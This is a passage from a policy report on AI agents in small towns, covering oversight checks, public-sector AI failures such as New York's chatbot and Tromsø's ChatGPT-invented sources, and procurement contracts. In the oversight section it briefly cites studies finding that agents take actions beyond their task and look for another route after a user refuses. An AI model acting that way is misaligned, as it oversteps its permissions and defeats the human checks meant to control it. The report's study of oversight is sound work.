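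Fast patching also has drawbacks. Johnson reports that the recent outages in the United States appear to result partly from widespread patching of flaws that AI had found. Occasionally losing email for a morning is still much better than having an intruder in the mailbox, and the objection is correct on the narrow point that a small town should not run its own servers.

But the objection applies only to the part of the chain that the large supplier controls. Microsoft can secure its data centres, but it can't tell whether a technician who gives an agent access to all the mail meant to do so, and it will accept a valid credential from a backup company until somebody reports it stolen. In the October 2026 attack, one of the world's largest cloud suppliers held the customers' data, and the attacker got in through a smaller company to which the customers' MSPs had given access. Palmer (2026),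 in *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*, describes the suspected route as stolen tokens that gave full access to clients' environments.

Every agent, plug-in and add-on that a customer connects to a well-defended platform brings in another company of this kind, and some of these companies have a handful of employees. The town can get most of the benefit of a large supplier by keeping these connections few. Once a year, somebody could open the list of programs with access to the town's accounts, which an administrator can usually display in a few minutes, and remove any that nobody recognises. If only the integrator can open the list, the town should ask for a copy and ask whether the credential that opens its mailbox also opens anyone else's.

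## How people check what agents do

A well-secured agent can still email a water bill to the wrong resident. An organisation can catch such mistakes in four ways: someone approves each action before it happens, someone checks a sample afterwards, software raises an alert when the agent does something unusual, or the people affected complain. These methods catch different errors and require widely varying amounts of staff time.

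### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | Visible mistakes, before they do harm | Mistakes that look plausible | Grows with every action, and residents have to wait |
| Random sample afterwards | Frequent errors, including ones nobody complains about | Most individual errors | As much as the organisation sets aside |
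| Alerts | Sudden changes, such as 50 tickets closed in an hour | A single wrong answer that looks normal | Little on quiet days, but false alarms take time too |
| Complaints | Errors that somebody outside notices and minds | Errors in records that the person affected never sees | None until a complaint arrives, then perhaps hours |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual roles for a person overseeing AI: approving each decision ("in the loop"), stepping in on exceptions ("on the loop"), or setting goals and reviewing overall results ("over the loop"). The list doesn't include complaints because residents do that checking. But an office with no spare staff has only complaints to rely on if nobody sets up another check.

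With alerts, staff in a small office only have to look when something unusual happens, but somebody has to decide what counts as unusual. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight in public services depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. False alarms also take up reviewers' time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checks in America's food assistance programme, assumes that a reviewer spends five minutes on each case the AI flags, whether or not it contains an error.

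Complaints are taking more work to handle. A person Fenning interviewed had heard of councils flooded with AI-written complaints and hundreds of AI-written information requests. A genuine report that the town's agent gave a wrong deadline could easily get lost among them.

### What one hour of checking covers

Suppose the integrator's agent takes 300 actions a day across its 60 towns, and checking one action takes two minutes. Checking them all would take ten hours, more than a working day. A technician with one hour to spare can check 30 actions, or 10%.

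If 2% of an agent's 300 daily actions are wrong, it makes six errors a day. A random sample of 30 actions contains 0.6 of them on average, and on 53% of days it contains none, so a technician who finds no errors one day has learned very little. Over 20 working days, the samples would contain about 12 errors, enough to give a rough error rate and perhaps to show that several errors come from the same outdated document. Sampling is a good way to improve an agent, but it won't protect a particular resident because it misses most errors.

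Now suppose that 30 of the 300 actions are hard to undo, such as emailing somebody a copy of a bill. The technician spends the same hour approving those 30 in advance and lets the other 270 run unchecked. If both kinds of action go wrong equally often, the daily averages are:

| | Random sample of 30 | Approval of the 30 irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the technician sees | 0.6 | 0.6 |
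| Irreversible errors the technician sees | 0.06, after the harm | 0.6, before the harm |
| Irreversible errors nobody checks | 0.54 | 0 |
| Reversible errors nobody checks | 4.86 | 5.4 |

The technician sees no more errors than before, but now sees all the irreversible ones, which matter most. In a year of 250 working days, the agent would attempt 150 of these. Random sampling would find 15 of them, too late to prevent them, while requiring the technician's approval would give the technician a chance to stop all 150.

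This leaves the other 270 actions unchecked. A wrongly closed repair ticket is easy to reopen, but only if somebody notices the mistake. To catch such errors, the town would have to rely on alerts and complaints, or find another half hour to check a small sample.

The towns could also do the checking themselves. Each town has only five actions a day, so its clerk could check them all in ten minutes. Approving only the irreversible ones would take about two minutes every other day. The clerk also knows the town and might notice that a bill is going to the wrong Mrs Miller, which a technician 100 kilometres away would not. Having so few actions to check is one of the few advantages a small town has here, and the town loses it if the integrator reviews actions centrally.

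Reducing errors saves more time than any method of checking. In one council project that Fenning reviewed, the first AI version was right 63% of the time, while a simpler data science method reached 95%.

### Whether reviewers notice errors

All this assumes that people recognise errors when they see them. The food assistance simulation assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. If the technician did as well, approval would stop 120 of the 150 irreversible errors a year. However, experiments on how well people catch errors have had mixed results.

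Few studies of how people check AI output involve public servants. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when it was accurate. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people identified something, received advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in 3.9%. Those rates are low, but the participants had already formed their own view. A clerk who sees only the agent's proposal has nothing to compare it with and may well do worse. The experiment also didn't measure how often people miss something the AI has missed.

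*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested how well people check the paperwork in debt cases that courts decide without hearing from the debtor. Reviewers were right about the date of the last payment 78% of the time on their own and 87% of the time with AI help. When the AI was wrong, however, assisted reviewers tended to do slightly worse than people working without it.

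The results are more worrying for agents that ask permission. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do. Of their 140 rules, 114 only told the agent to ask each time. The agents then took 148 actions that went beyond their task, and users had personally approved 133 of them. A flat ban on sharing private data would have blocked every overreach of that kind without blocking anything the tasks required. This is a strong argument for small organisations to decide such limits once, in the settings, rather than leave busy staff to judge each request.

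Part of the problem is the number of requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. The reviewer reads the five carefully but by the three-hundredth routine request is clicking "approve" out of habit, so the system with more oversight may be less safe. There are signs of this in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 of the 105, including some of the same reports, the request didn't make clear what would happen to the files. People who use agents at work may be more technical than a town clerk, but they also get tired of reviewing requests.

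*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a more encouraging measurement by Anthropic, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted agents more often. These users may have moved from checking every action to watching for problems, which is sensible if they can recognize them.

The form of an approval request also matters. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared two kinds of AI help for people deciding which law a piece of illegal online content broke. One explained the AI's answer in the usual way. The other was "evaluative", which generally means setting out the evidence for and against the options instead of defending one. When the AI was wrong, people with evaluative help chose the right law 28 percentage points more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners,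 recommends that requests show whether an action can be undone. It also notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, so a clerk who clicks "no" should check what the agent does next.

Other suggestions suit larger organisations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating reviewers between tasks, matching them to work they understand, and having them regularly do the work without AI. A town with one clerk can't rotate reviewers, but the clerk could still answer residents' questions without AI one morning a month. This would keep the clerk familiar with the rules and show which documents are out of date.

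### AI notes in social work

British social work is a large real-world test of human checking, although the AI tools involved write notes and are not agents. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the Christian charity CARE, cites Ada Lovelace Institute research which found that 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care. The software records a conversation with a client and drafts notes, which the social worker then corrects.

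The institute interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Many were enthusiastic about the time they saved with AI transcription tools. Parker (2026), who works at the institute, argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, but that poorly reviewed notes could have serious consequences.

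The mistakes included invented signs of suicide risk and trouble with some accents. According to Fenning, social workers caught the problems when they reviewed the notes, but the fear is that others will be missed. CARE, however, reports false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. The institute can count only the errors that somebody noticed, so the interviews can't show what share the social workers missed.

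A social worker who corrects notes the same afternoon has a good chance of spotting an invented remark about suicide. It is much harder to notice that the software left out something the client said, or to remember the exact words a week later. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) raises the same problem with police interviews. Officers won't remember a whole conversation, and comparing the text with the recording takes a long time. Listening to an hour's interview again takes another hour, which could use up all the time the tool saved.

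The social workers also disagreed about how reliable the tools were and what a "human in the loop" should do, according to a passage from the study quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. They still took full responsibility for the results.

### Wrong answers in New York and Tromsø

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 city web pages. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 with questions about city rules. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), its answers included that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal there. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

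Fortune (2024) reported that Eric Adams, then the mayor, admitted the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online. The city added a notice telling users to "always double-check" the answers, according to THE CITY (2024). This moved the checking to the business owners, who had used the chatbot because they didn't know the rules. The city also improved some answers and apparently limited which questions the chatbot would answer.

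The chatbot stayed up for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the journalists' original report of their test and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. It was gone by 4 February. Testing it before launch on a short list of questions with known answers, such as the 20 suggested for the invented town, would probably have exposed the minimum wage error.

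The second case comes from Tromsø in northern Norway, where the municipality used ChatGPT to help write a report on closing schools. Someone on the project had ChatGPT summarise a text about school sizes and then asked it for sources. It made up seven, according to PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), which the municipality commissioned. Tromsø has 36 school buildings and is much bigger than the invented town, but the mistake required no special technology.

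The municipality published the report for consultation on 18 February 2025. Teacher trainers at the local university couldn't find several of the cited works and contacted the press. The newspaper iTromsø searched library and research databases and phoned researchers cited in the report, according to its own account, *Skolen min* (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026). The municipality stopped the consultation and withdrew the report. Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reported that the municipality's education director resigned. In April 2026 the municipality was still seeking a contractor to prepare a new evidence base, according to its tender notice, *Knowledge basis nursery and school structure Tromsø municipality* (2026).

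PwC found that someone inside had commented on the draft to ask whether AI had generated the sources. Nobody was responsible for following up the comment, and it went no further. The group began checking the reference list but ran out of time. Managers received the report on the Friday before its Monday presentation, and their review was too general to catch a false reference.

PwC concluded that AI hadn't influenced the proposal, since the council had decided in 2021 to have fewer and larger schools, but that may be too generous. After a long dispute, the county governor ruled that ChatGPT logs fall under Norway's freedom of information law, and iTromsø obtained several hundred pages of them. It then reported that the municipality had asked ChatGPT which schools could close. This doesn't prove that anyone followed the answer, but it does mean the municipality used ChatGPT for much more than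 help with references.

A participant told Lyu and colleagues about a social worker in Britain who used Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary described something completely different. If the social worker had not read the summary, the client might have received the wrong care plan.

In all three cases, the people who found the errors knew the subject independently of the AI. The reporters knew the city's laws, the university staff knew the research, and the social worker knew the client. A reviewer who knows only what the AI has written can correct little beyond its spelling. These cases are a skewed sample, because errors that staff quietly fix don't reach the newspapers.

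### Policies, named people, registers and incident records

Tromsø's AI policy required staff never to assume that AI text was correct. It came into force in September 2024, when the school project was already under way. The municipality announced the policy on the intranet but offered no training, and the policy did not list which AI tools staff could use. The project's risk analysis covered 21 risks, including unrest among staff and too little time, but not AI.

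A participant in the study by Lyu and colleagues doubted that having a policy necessarily changes what people do. Many councils in the English survey had no policy. Policies also go out of date. One council in Fenning's interviews reviews its policy at least once a year. It requires a human to check all decisions but expects to relax this for simple regulatory ones.

More advanced councils have several formal checks. In one authority, three officers described a project board, an ethics board that reviews each tool before it leaves the pilot stage, and separate assessments of data protection and equality. A town with only one clerk can't do the same. Dedyaev writes that American local governments have limited capacity and often rely on informal and inconsistent accountability measures for AI.

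Naming a responsible person takes far fewer resources, but that person needs some power to act. People working on special educational needs told Lyu and colleagues about a "liability mismatch" between those formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to act. In the invented town, the clerk might be responsible for the agent while only the integrator can change its instructions.

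Some governments list their AI systems in public registers, and councils in Britain have been trying out a national standard for the entries. Registers let residents know that a system exists, which they need to know before they can complain about it. However, offices may not do everything their entries describe. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined the entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers assess benefit claims. According to the entry, caseworkers always have the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may feel pressure to accept a result that looks objective.

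Incident records are probably the weakest part of this checking. Lyu and colleagues heard that error rates, complaints, privacy errors and near misses rarely come up when councils discuss AI. The social worker's wrong summary is known because somebody mentioned it in an interview. Outsiders record some incidents. The AI Incident Database has a public entry on the Tromsø case, *Incident 1009*, but it credits residents with finding the false sources and omits the colleague who had raised the question earlier.

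Reliable counts of how many small bodies have any of this are hard to find. The English survey left out the smallest councils and doesn't show whether the councils it covered follow their policies. Lyu and colleagues cite research that found fewer than 1% of UK public bodies had fully put responsible AI principles into practice, but doing so is much more demanding than keeping a list.

Two pages of records could be enough for a small town. The first would state what the agent does, who is responsible for it and how to stop it, and the town could publish most of this page as its register. The second would be a dated list of mistakes and near misses, with what somebody did about each. Five minutes per entry is enough, and after a year the town would learn more about its agent from this list than from a policy copied from a larger city.

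### Whether a human check only moves the blame

Critics object that a "human in the loop" often protects the organisation rather than the resident. The office buys an agent to save time, gives the clerk no extra time to check its work, and has the clerk click "approve". When something goes wrong, the organisation can point out that a person approved it, even though the clerk never chose the agent, can't change it and may not have understood the request.

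This danger is real in British social work, where social workers are fully accountable for what AI tools write despite a lack of training and guidance, according to the report summarised in Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026). The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so some organisations will also have a legal reason to put somebody's name on the form.

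An organisation can test whether the people who approve an AI agent's work are actually reviewing it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests auditing approvals at random, looking for people who approve faster than anyone could read, and tracking how often reviewers overrule the AI. It also proposes requiring reviewers to write down their reasons for the most serious decisions. These measures also protect the clerk who does the reviewing, since a log showing 200 approvals in an hour raises the question of why the office expected one person to handle that many.

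Overruling rates are less useful in a very small office. A clerk who approves one irreversible action every other day would handle about 62 in six months. If 2% of requests are wrong, there is a 29% chance that all 62 were correct, so a clerk who never refused one may still have been checking carefully. The integrator could instead occasionally send a wrong request that has no effect if approved, and see whether the clerk catches it. It should tell the clerk in advance and use the results to improve the requests, not to discipline anyone.

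An approval step works only if the clerk has time to read, enough knowledge to judge and permission to refuse. Where an office can't provide these, the critics are right, and the step does more harm than good because everyone else becomes less careful. The office should then remove the agent's access to the risky tool and have a person do that part of the job.

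## How small organisations buy agents and what their contracts say

The town's contract for an agent largely determines whether a clerk can stop it, read its logs or object to a new model. Public bodies follow a formal procedure for large purchases, which gives them time to settle these points, but local governments get many AI tools without it. Most of the research is about AI in general, and the best of it comes from American cities much larger than the invented town of 8,000 people.

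### An ordinary public purchase

If the town bought its agent through the full procedure, it would go through five steps:

1. Need: the clerk notices that half the phone calls are about bins and streetlights, and asks the council for a budget.
2. Specification: the town describes what the agent must do, such as filing requests in the existing repair system, and what it must never do.
3. Competition: the town publishes the specification, suppliers send proposals, and staff score them against criteria that they announced in advance.
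4. Contract: the town and the winner agree on price, duration, support and what happens when something goes wrong.
5. Renewal: before the contract ends, the town decides whether to extend it, renegotiate or start again.

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes how one city carried out the third step. Ten employees each scored every proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan, then met to pick three suppliers for a live demonstration. A town with one clerk can't do this, but the clerk and two council members could read the proposals instead.

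Even the full procedure may not let a town test an AI product before buying it. The cities had to sign before they could use a system that suppliers kept behind a paywall, and several employees regretted the contract terms once problems appeared. An agent's mistakes often show up only after residents start using it, so the town would benefit from negotiating a right to end the contract after a three-month trial.

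### How agents arrive without a tender

Johnson and colleagues conclude from interviews with staff that cities get most of their AI tools without a formal competition, though they didn't count purchases. There are four common ways to get a tool without one.

The simplest way to buy an agent is through a small purchase. Below a certain amount, government employees can often buy what they like with a government payment card. An IT director in one city had little idea what departments bought for less than a five-figure sum. One city's trial of generative AI cost $5.

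An update to existing software can add AI features without requiring a payment. Some suppliers refused to let cities opt out of them, and employees struggled to turn off features in office software that everybody depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but a city can drop a video service more easily than its water billing software.

A town can also use a contract that somebody else has negotiated. In Europe this is usually a framework agreement, which a central purchasing body has put out to tender and many public bodies can order from, often through a reseller. American cities "piggyback" on another government's contract. Both save a lot of work, but the town usually gets the existing terms. If the original buyer was thinking of laptops and email, those terms probably don't mention agents.

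Finally, a supplier may offer the tool as a free trial or a gift. Palantir, a data analysis company, donated its predictive policing software to New Orleans. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool without a proper way to get people's consent, and may have given the supplier residents' information to improve its models.

As a result, cities lose track of what AI they have. One employee told the researchers that their city had never bought anything involving AI, but colleagues knew that it had. Another city centrally reviews everything that involves a supplier, including gifts. A small town could copy this by requiring everyone to tell the clerk before connecting new software to the town's data, whatever the software costs.

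### A €72,000 purchase in three places

European buyers must count the value of the whole contract, so an agent at €18,000 a year counts as a €72,000 purchase over four years. Under EU rules, they must value an open-ended service contract at 48 months of payments, so a subscription of €1,500 a month also counts as €72,000. They may not split a contract to stay below a threshold.

In 2026 and 2027, EU tendering rules apply to local authority contracts worth €216,000 or more. National rules apply to smaller contracts. At exchange rates of £0.87 and $1.17 to the euro, the agent would cost about £75,000 including British VAT, or $84,000 without VAT.

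| Place | Threshold | What the purchase triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | €50,000 before VAT, under a 2023 government circular | The council has to advertise the contract on the national tender website |
| England | £30,000 for basic duties and £207,720 for the full rules, both including VAT, in 2026 and 2027 | The council has to publish details of the contract after signing it. Its own rules often require about three quotes |
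| Texas | $100,000, since September 2025 | No formal bidding. A city has to contact two local firms from a state list of businesses owned by veterans with service-related disabilities, if there are any |

The same agent therefore needs a public competition in Ireland, probably a few quotes in England, and very little in Texas. Before September 2025, the Texas threshold was $50,000, so the city would have had to invite bids. These thresholds change, every two years in the EU and Britain, so a buyer should look up the current ones.

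None of these checks depends on what the agent can do. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that thresholds exist to "triage risk", with price as the measure of risk. Price works tolerably well for school buses, but an agent that can read every mailbox in the town hall may cost too little to trigger a review. It would be safer to base that decision on the agent's permissions.

### What staff in seven American cities reported

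Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and compared their accounts with purchasing handbooks and contract templates. Only three of the 19 worked in small cities, which the researchers define as those with fewer than 200,000 residents. The researchers found participants through personal contacts and acknowledge that large cities are overrepresented. Their funders included a Carnegie Mellon University research fund, the US National Science Foundation and the consultancy PwC.

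Five of the seven cities couldn't develop AI themselves, so they relied on suppliers' information for nearly everything. Suppliers often volunteered little. In one chatbot purchase, the risk of wrong answers was "not part of the conversation". Cities that did ask questions could struggle to evaluate the replies. A privacy specialist whose department requested accuracy figures wondered how anyone there could tell whether a figure was good.

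Other suppliers wouldn't say whether they would train their models on the city's data, or how accurate a system was for different groups of people. They often said this information was proprietary. One city had trouble reaching its supplier and then discovered that its contract allowed only five support phone calls.

The power to refuse a purchase helped most. Rebecca (a pseudonym in the study), an IT director in a city whose council had made AI reviews compulsory, turned a product down when its supplier called basic performance figures proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could raise the same objection but had no say in the final decision, and the purchase went ahead.

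Three of the cities had set up separate AI reviews that could also cover free and cheap tools. Reviewers sorted requests by risk, so a harmless tool could get approval the next day. The interviews are more than two years old, and more cities have probably set up similar reviews since. Small towns have one advantage over these cities, which is that the clerk who reviews a product may sit next to the person who signs the contract.

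### What suppliers disclose on the AI FactSheet

A town can send suppliers a standard form instead of writing its own questions. The GovAI Coalition publishes one called the AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions about how a system works, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and who is responsible for it. The coalition is a group of American state and local governments that began in 2023 and now has more than 600 public bodies as members. It puts completed forms in a searchable register, and suppliers that want to join have to fill one in.

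Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied all 39 completed forms that the coalition had received by October 2025, including some that weren't public. They also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total. Two researchers independently scored the answers on four topics, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. They judged how much a supplier had disclosed, not whether it was true. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, and 3 meant substantive information. The two researchers discussed any differences until they agreed on a score.

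Suppliers scored best on explaining their product's purpose and limits, but only 16 of the 39 got the top score for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, ten got the middle one, and the remaining seven gave a substantive answer. One supplier said it had used "tens of thousands of images" but didn't describe them. When asked about responsible use of AI in their own organisation, many suppliers left the field blank, gave a broken link or replied that the work was in progress.

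Suppliers gave just as little detail about testing. The paper gives both 21 and 22 as the number of suppliers that got the lowest score. Of the 21 that reported no results, 18 mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no figure. Those that did give figures often didn't say what they had tested. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which could mean its product answered 90% of easy questions correctly. No supplier reported a result on a public test dataset, so a buyer couldn't compare two products.

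The interviews help explain these gaps. Suppliers saw the form partly as advertising and worried that competitors could read their answers in the register or get them through public records requests. Many also didn't know the answers. A company that builds on OpenAI's GPT, for example, has no access to the data behind it. One suggestion was to add a checkbox for common models.

Some agencies looked to the forms for evidence that a product was good enough to buy, but mostly didn't find it. They often fell back on security certificates such as SOC 2, which cover how a company runs its systems, not whether its chatbot gives correct answers. A finance specialist from a city of just over 20,000 people, the smallest place in the study, had no interest in the technology and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem. Other agencies used the forms to start a conversation with suppliers.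 One supplier felt safe enough to give a privacy specialist a candid, imperfect answer, and the two sides improved the system together.

Kuehnert and colleagues recommend this last use and advise the coalition not to certify products on the basis of the forms alone. The advice seems sound. If a supplier claims 90% accuracy, the town has reason to ask it to answer the town's own 20 test questions. For an agent, the town should also ask which connectors it uses, whose account it signs in with and who can read its logs. Those answers would help a clerk more than a description of the training data, and an integrator should know them.

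The suppliers in this study had all chosen to take part in the coalition, so others may disclose even less. But a supplier might be franker in a confidential reply than on a public form. Three of this study's four authors also worked on the seven-city study, and the team volunteered in the coalition while doing the research, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

### Model clauses and standard terms

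Buyers can use a contract to require what they could only request through a voluntary form. The European Commission supports a set of clauses, last updated in early 2025, that public buyers can attach to AI contracts. One version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version is for all other systems. Buyers don't have to use the clauses, which the Commission describes as a working document, not its official position.

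Suppliers usually start from their own terms. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) compares the published terms of providers of AI tools for programmers as of February 2026. Common clauses make customers use the product at their own risk, exclude warranties and cap the damages the provider pays. Under OpenAI's terms, customers own the output but "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness", so a town on such terms would be responsible for its agent's wrong answers.

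The middle column of the table comes from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The right-hand column combines the published terms, the Microsoft defaults and notices described earlier, and what buyers have reported. Terms differ between suppliers, so a town has to check its own contract.

| Point | EU model clauses, high-risk version | Typical of suppliers' terms |
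|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The buyer describes the purpose in an annex | The customer has to check the output |
| Data use | Only to carry out the contract, unless the buyer agrees to more | Some providers may use content to improve their service |
| Model changes | New documentation after a substantial change | The supplier decides; Microsoft gave 30 days' notice of one change |
| Logs | The supplier keeps them for the whole contract, then hands them over | Copilot Studio deletes transcripts after 30 days by default |
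| Incidents | The supplier corrects faults and informs the buyer, with no deadline in hours | Notice of personal data breaches, where the law requires it |
| Liability | The supplier covers claims over intellectual property and data protection | No warranty, and a cap on damages |
| Audit | Once a year, and after a substantial change | Often no access to the model |
| Exit | The supplier hands over the buyer's data in a common file format | Depends on the product |

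The model clauses are much better for the buyer, and some of them suit agents well. The supplier has to build in a way to stop the system safely and, if the buyer asks, test the system in the buyer's own environment. The agreed purpose also includes what the supplier promised in its sales material, so a company that advertised an agent and delivered a chatbot could be in breach of contract.

But a town that copied the clauses unchanged would still have gaps in its contract. The clauses don't require the supplier to give warning before a model change. The supplier must provide new documentation only if a change affects the system's purpose or its compliance with the clauses, so a new model that answers in a different tone might not count. The rules on data cover data sets "used in the development" of the system, and residents' everyday messages may fall outside that definition unless the town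 lists them. The clauses also contain a drafting error, since the definition of the purpose refers to Annex B but the space for describing it is in Annex A.

Liability is another gap. The supplier's promise covers infringements of rights such as copyright and data protection, but it doesn't clearly cover a resident who misses a deadline because the agent gave the wrong date. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says suppliers are likely to resist promising how agents will behave, because unwanted actions are so hard to predict. That is a fair reason not to promise that the agent will never make a mistake, but a weak reason not to promise what it has permission to do. An integrator knows whether it has connected the tool that closes repair tickets. If it hasn't, it can accept liability for any ticket the agent closes.

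The right to an audit is of limited use to a small town, because the town pays the auditor and also owes the supplier a reasonable fee unless the audit finds a breach. If an auditor charged €1,000 a day, five days would cost 28% of the agent's annual price. The auditor may also be unable to look inside the model. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppliers' contracts generally bar colleges from inspecting or changing the systems that predict which students will drop out. The clerk would gain more from a right to see the agent's settings and logs free of charge.

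The lighter version of the clauses, which would suit the town's repair agent, still requires logs, human oversight and a way to stop the system, according to the Swedish text, the European Commission's *Standardavtalsklausuler för offentlig upphandling av AI-system utan hög risk* (2025). It also requires the supplier to help explain individual decisions to the people affected, which is optional in the high-risk version. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that the lighter version places AI Act duties on suppliers that the Act itself would not bind, and that the official commentary accepts this may sometimes be disproportionate. These duties might deter a three-person integrator from bidding.

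The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells makes a more basic criticism in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*. The clauses require a suitable level of accuracy and security but leave the details to annexes that are blank or nearly blank. A competing set from the Society for Computers and Law, a British association, includes a duty to go back to an earlier version when the AI malfunctions. Many of its other duties depend on "Good Industry Practice", which the parties must define themselves, so a supplier could accept wording that favours the customer and then weaken it through the definition.

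Filling in those annexes for a hospital or a tax office takes expertise. The town's agent is simpler, and a few lines might be enough. They could require it to answer at least 19 of the 20 test questions correctly, never reveal who complained about whom, and have no access to the tool that closes tickets. A procurement scholar would want more, but the clerk could check these requirements in an afternoon.

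### What a small buyer can negotiate

If all 60 of the integrator's towns pay €18,000 a year, each accounts for 1.7% of the €1.08 million total. The integrator would rather not lose a customer, but it won't change how it does business to keep one. Larger suppliers have even less reason to accommodate a single town. Lyu and colleagues cite a total of over £1 billion for Microsoft's contracts with the British public sector since 2018, nearly three times the total for Palantir, which ranks second.

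So the town should accept that it can't change the terms of the model developer or the platform, and put its effort into the contract with the integrator. The integrator can't pass on rights it doesn't have, but it controls the agent's configuration, and several useful promises would cost it little:

- It forwards any notice of a model change within five working days and runs the town's test questions on the new model.
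- It gives the clerk a login that can stop the agent and read its logs.
- It asks for written consent before it adds a connector, a tool or a new use.
- It doesn't use residents' messages to train models, and has checked that its own suppliers don't either.
- It reports a serious error within 24 hours, even if the error happened in another town that uses the same template.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a similar ban on training. It also recommends requiring suppliers to report data breaches quickly enough for the customer to meet its own reporting deadline, which is 72 hours under EU law. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), which proposes minimum clauses for AI in public spaces, adds a list of forbidden uses and agreed triggers for pausing a system. For the town, one trigger could be two wrong answers about a legal deadline in the same month.

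A contract can divide work and liability, but it can't change anyone's legal role under the AI Act, as *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) notes. A clause making the integrator "responsible for compliance" would not release the town from its own duties.

The best time to ask for contract changes is before signing, and the next best is a few months before renewal. Between those times, the town has little to offer the vendor in return. The experience of the seven cities suggests that the town also has to be willing to walk away. That is easier before the first contract, when the town still answers its phones without an agent, than after residents and staff have got used to one.

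### Buying together

Twenty of the 60 towns would together provide a third of the integrator's income from the agent, or €360,000 a year, so the integrator would probably read their list of demands carefully. The towns could also share the work of preparing a proper tender. If it took 120 hours, each town's share would be six hours.

However, joint buying makes the procedure more demanding. Three towns that each spend €72,000 reach €216,000 together, the threshold at which the EU's tendering rules apply. One of the members, or a shared IT body, has to know how to run such a tender, and the towns have to agree on what they want. Any town that joins later inherits the terms, so the group should settle the points about agents in the first contract, even if some members only want a chatbot for now.

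The GovAI Coalition offers American governments a lighter form of cooperation through its Vendor Agreement, a contract addendum that requires suppliers to plan for incidents, fix them and let the customer monitor performance. Most of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied intended to use only the parts that mattered most to them. That is sensible for each city, but suppliers then still face different requirements from every customer, and the members lose some of the bargaining power of asking for the same terms.

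In Britain, the LGA wants collective purchasing of AI, and the Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed a temporary national taskforce on how councils buy it (Machirori and Studman, 2024, *Spending wisely*). The institute's researchers examined 16 pieces of guidance and legislation and found no clear and consistent account of how to buy AI in the public interest (National Technology News, *Local government needs more support on AI procurement, says Ada Lovelace Institute*). *Time to reform the procurement of AI in local government* (Machirori) later set out priorities for the taskforce: mapping how government uses AI, studying the power of dominant suppliers, developing contract templates, coordinating training and giving councils with few resources someone independent to call.

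That last item would probably help a small council most. A template is of limited use to a buyer who can't fill in the blanks, as the EU's clauses show, and an adviser could fill them in within an hour. Central negotiation with the largest suppliers would also help, since no council can do that alone. GDS Local, the national digital team for councils, would be an obvious choice for both tasks.

A regulator can change the terms that suppliers offer, although a taskforce could not force them to agree. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires the firms it regulates to make sure that IT contractors give them, their auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes how suppliers responded with special terms for financial customers. A similar rule for councils might lead suppliers to offer a local government version of their contracts.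 Until they did, though, councils would be responsible for securing terms that they can't get, and the smallest councils would suffer most.

### Small firms

Procurement law doesn't govern how the cleaning company buys. The owner can choose an agent quickly, which saves months, but nobody has to compare offers or read the terms. If the agent comes with software the company already uses, accepting the contract may take one click.

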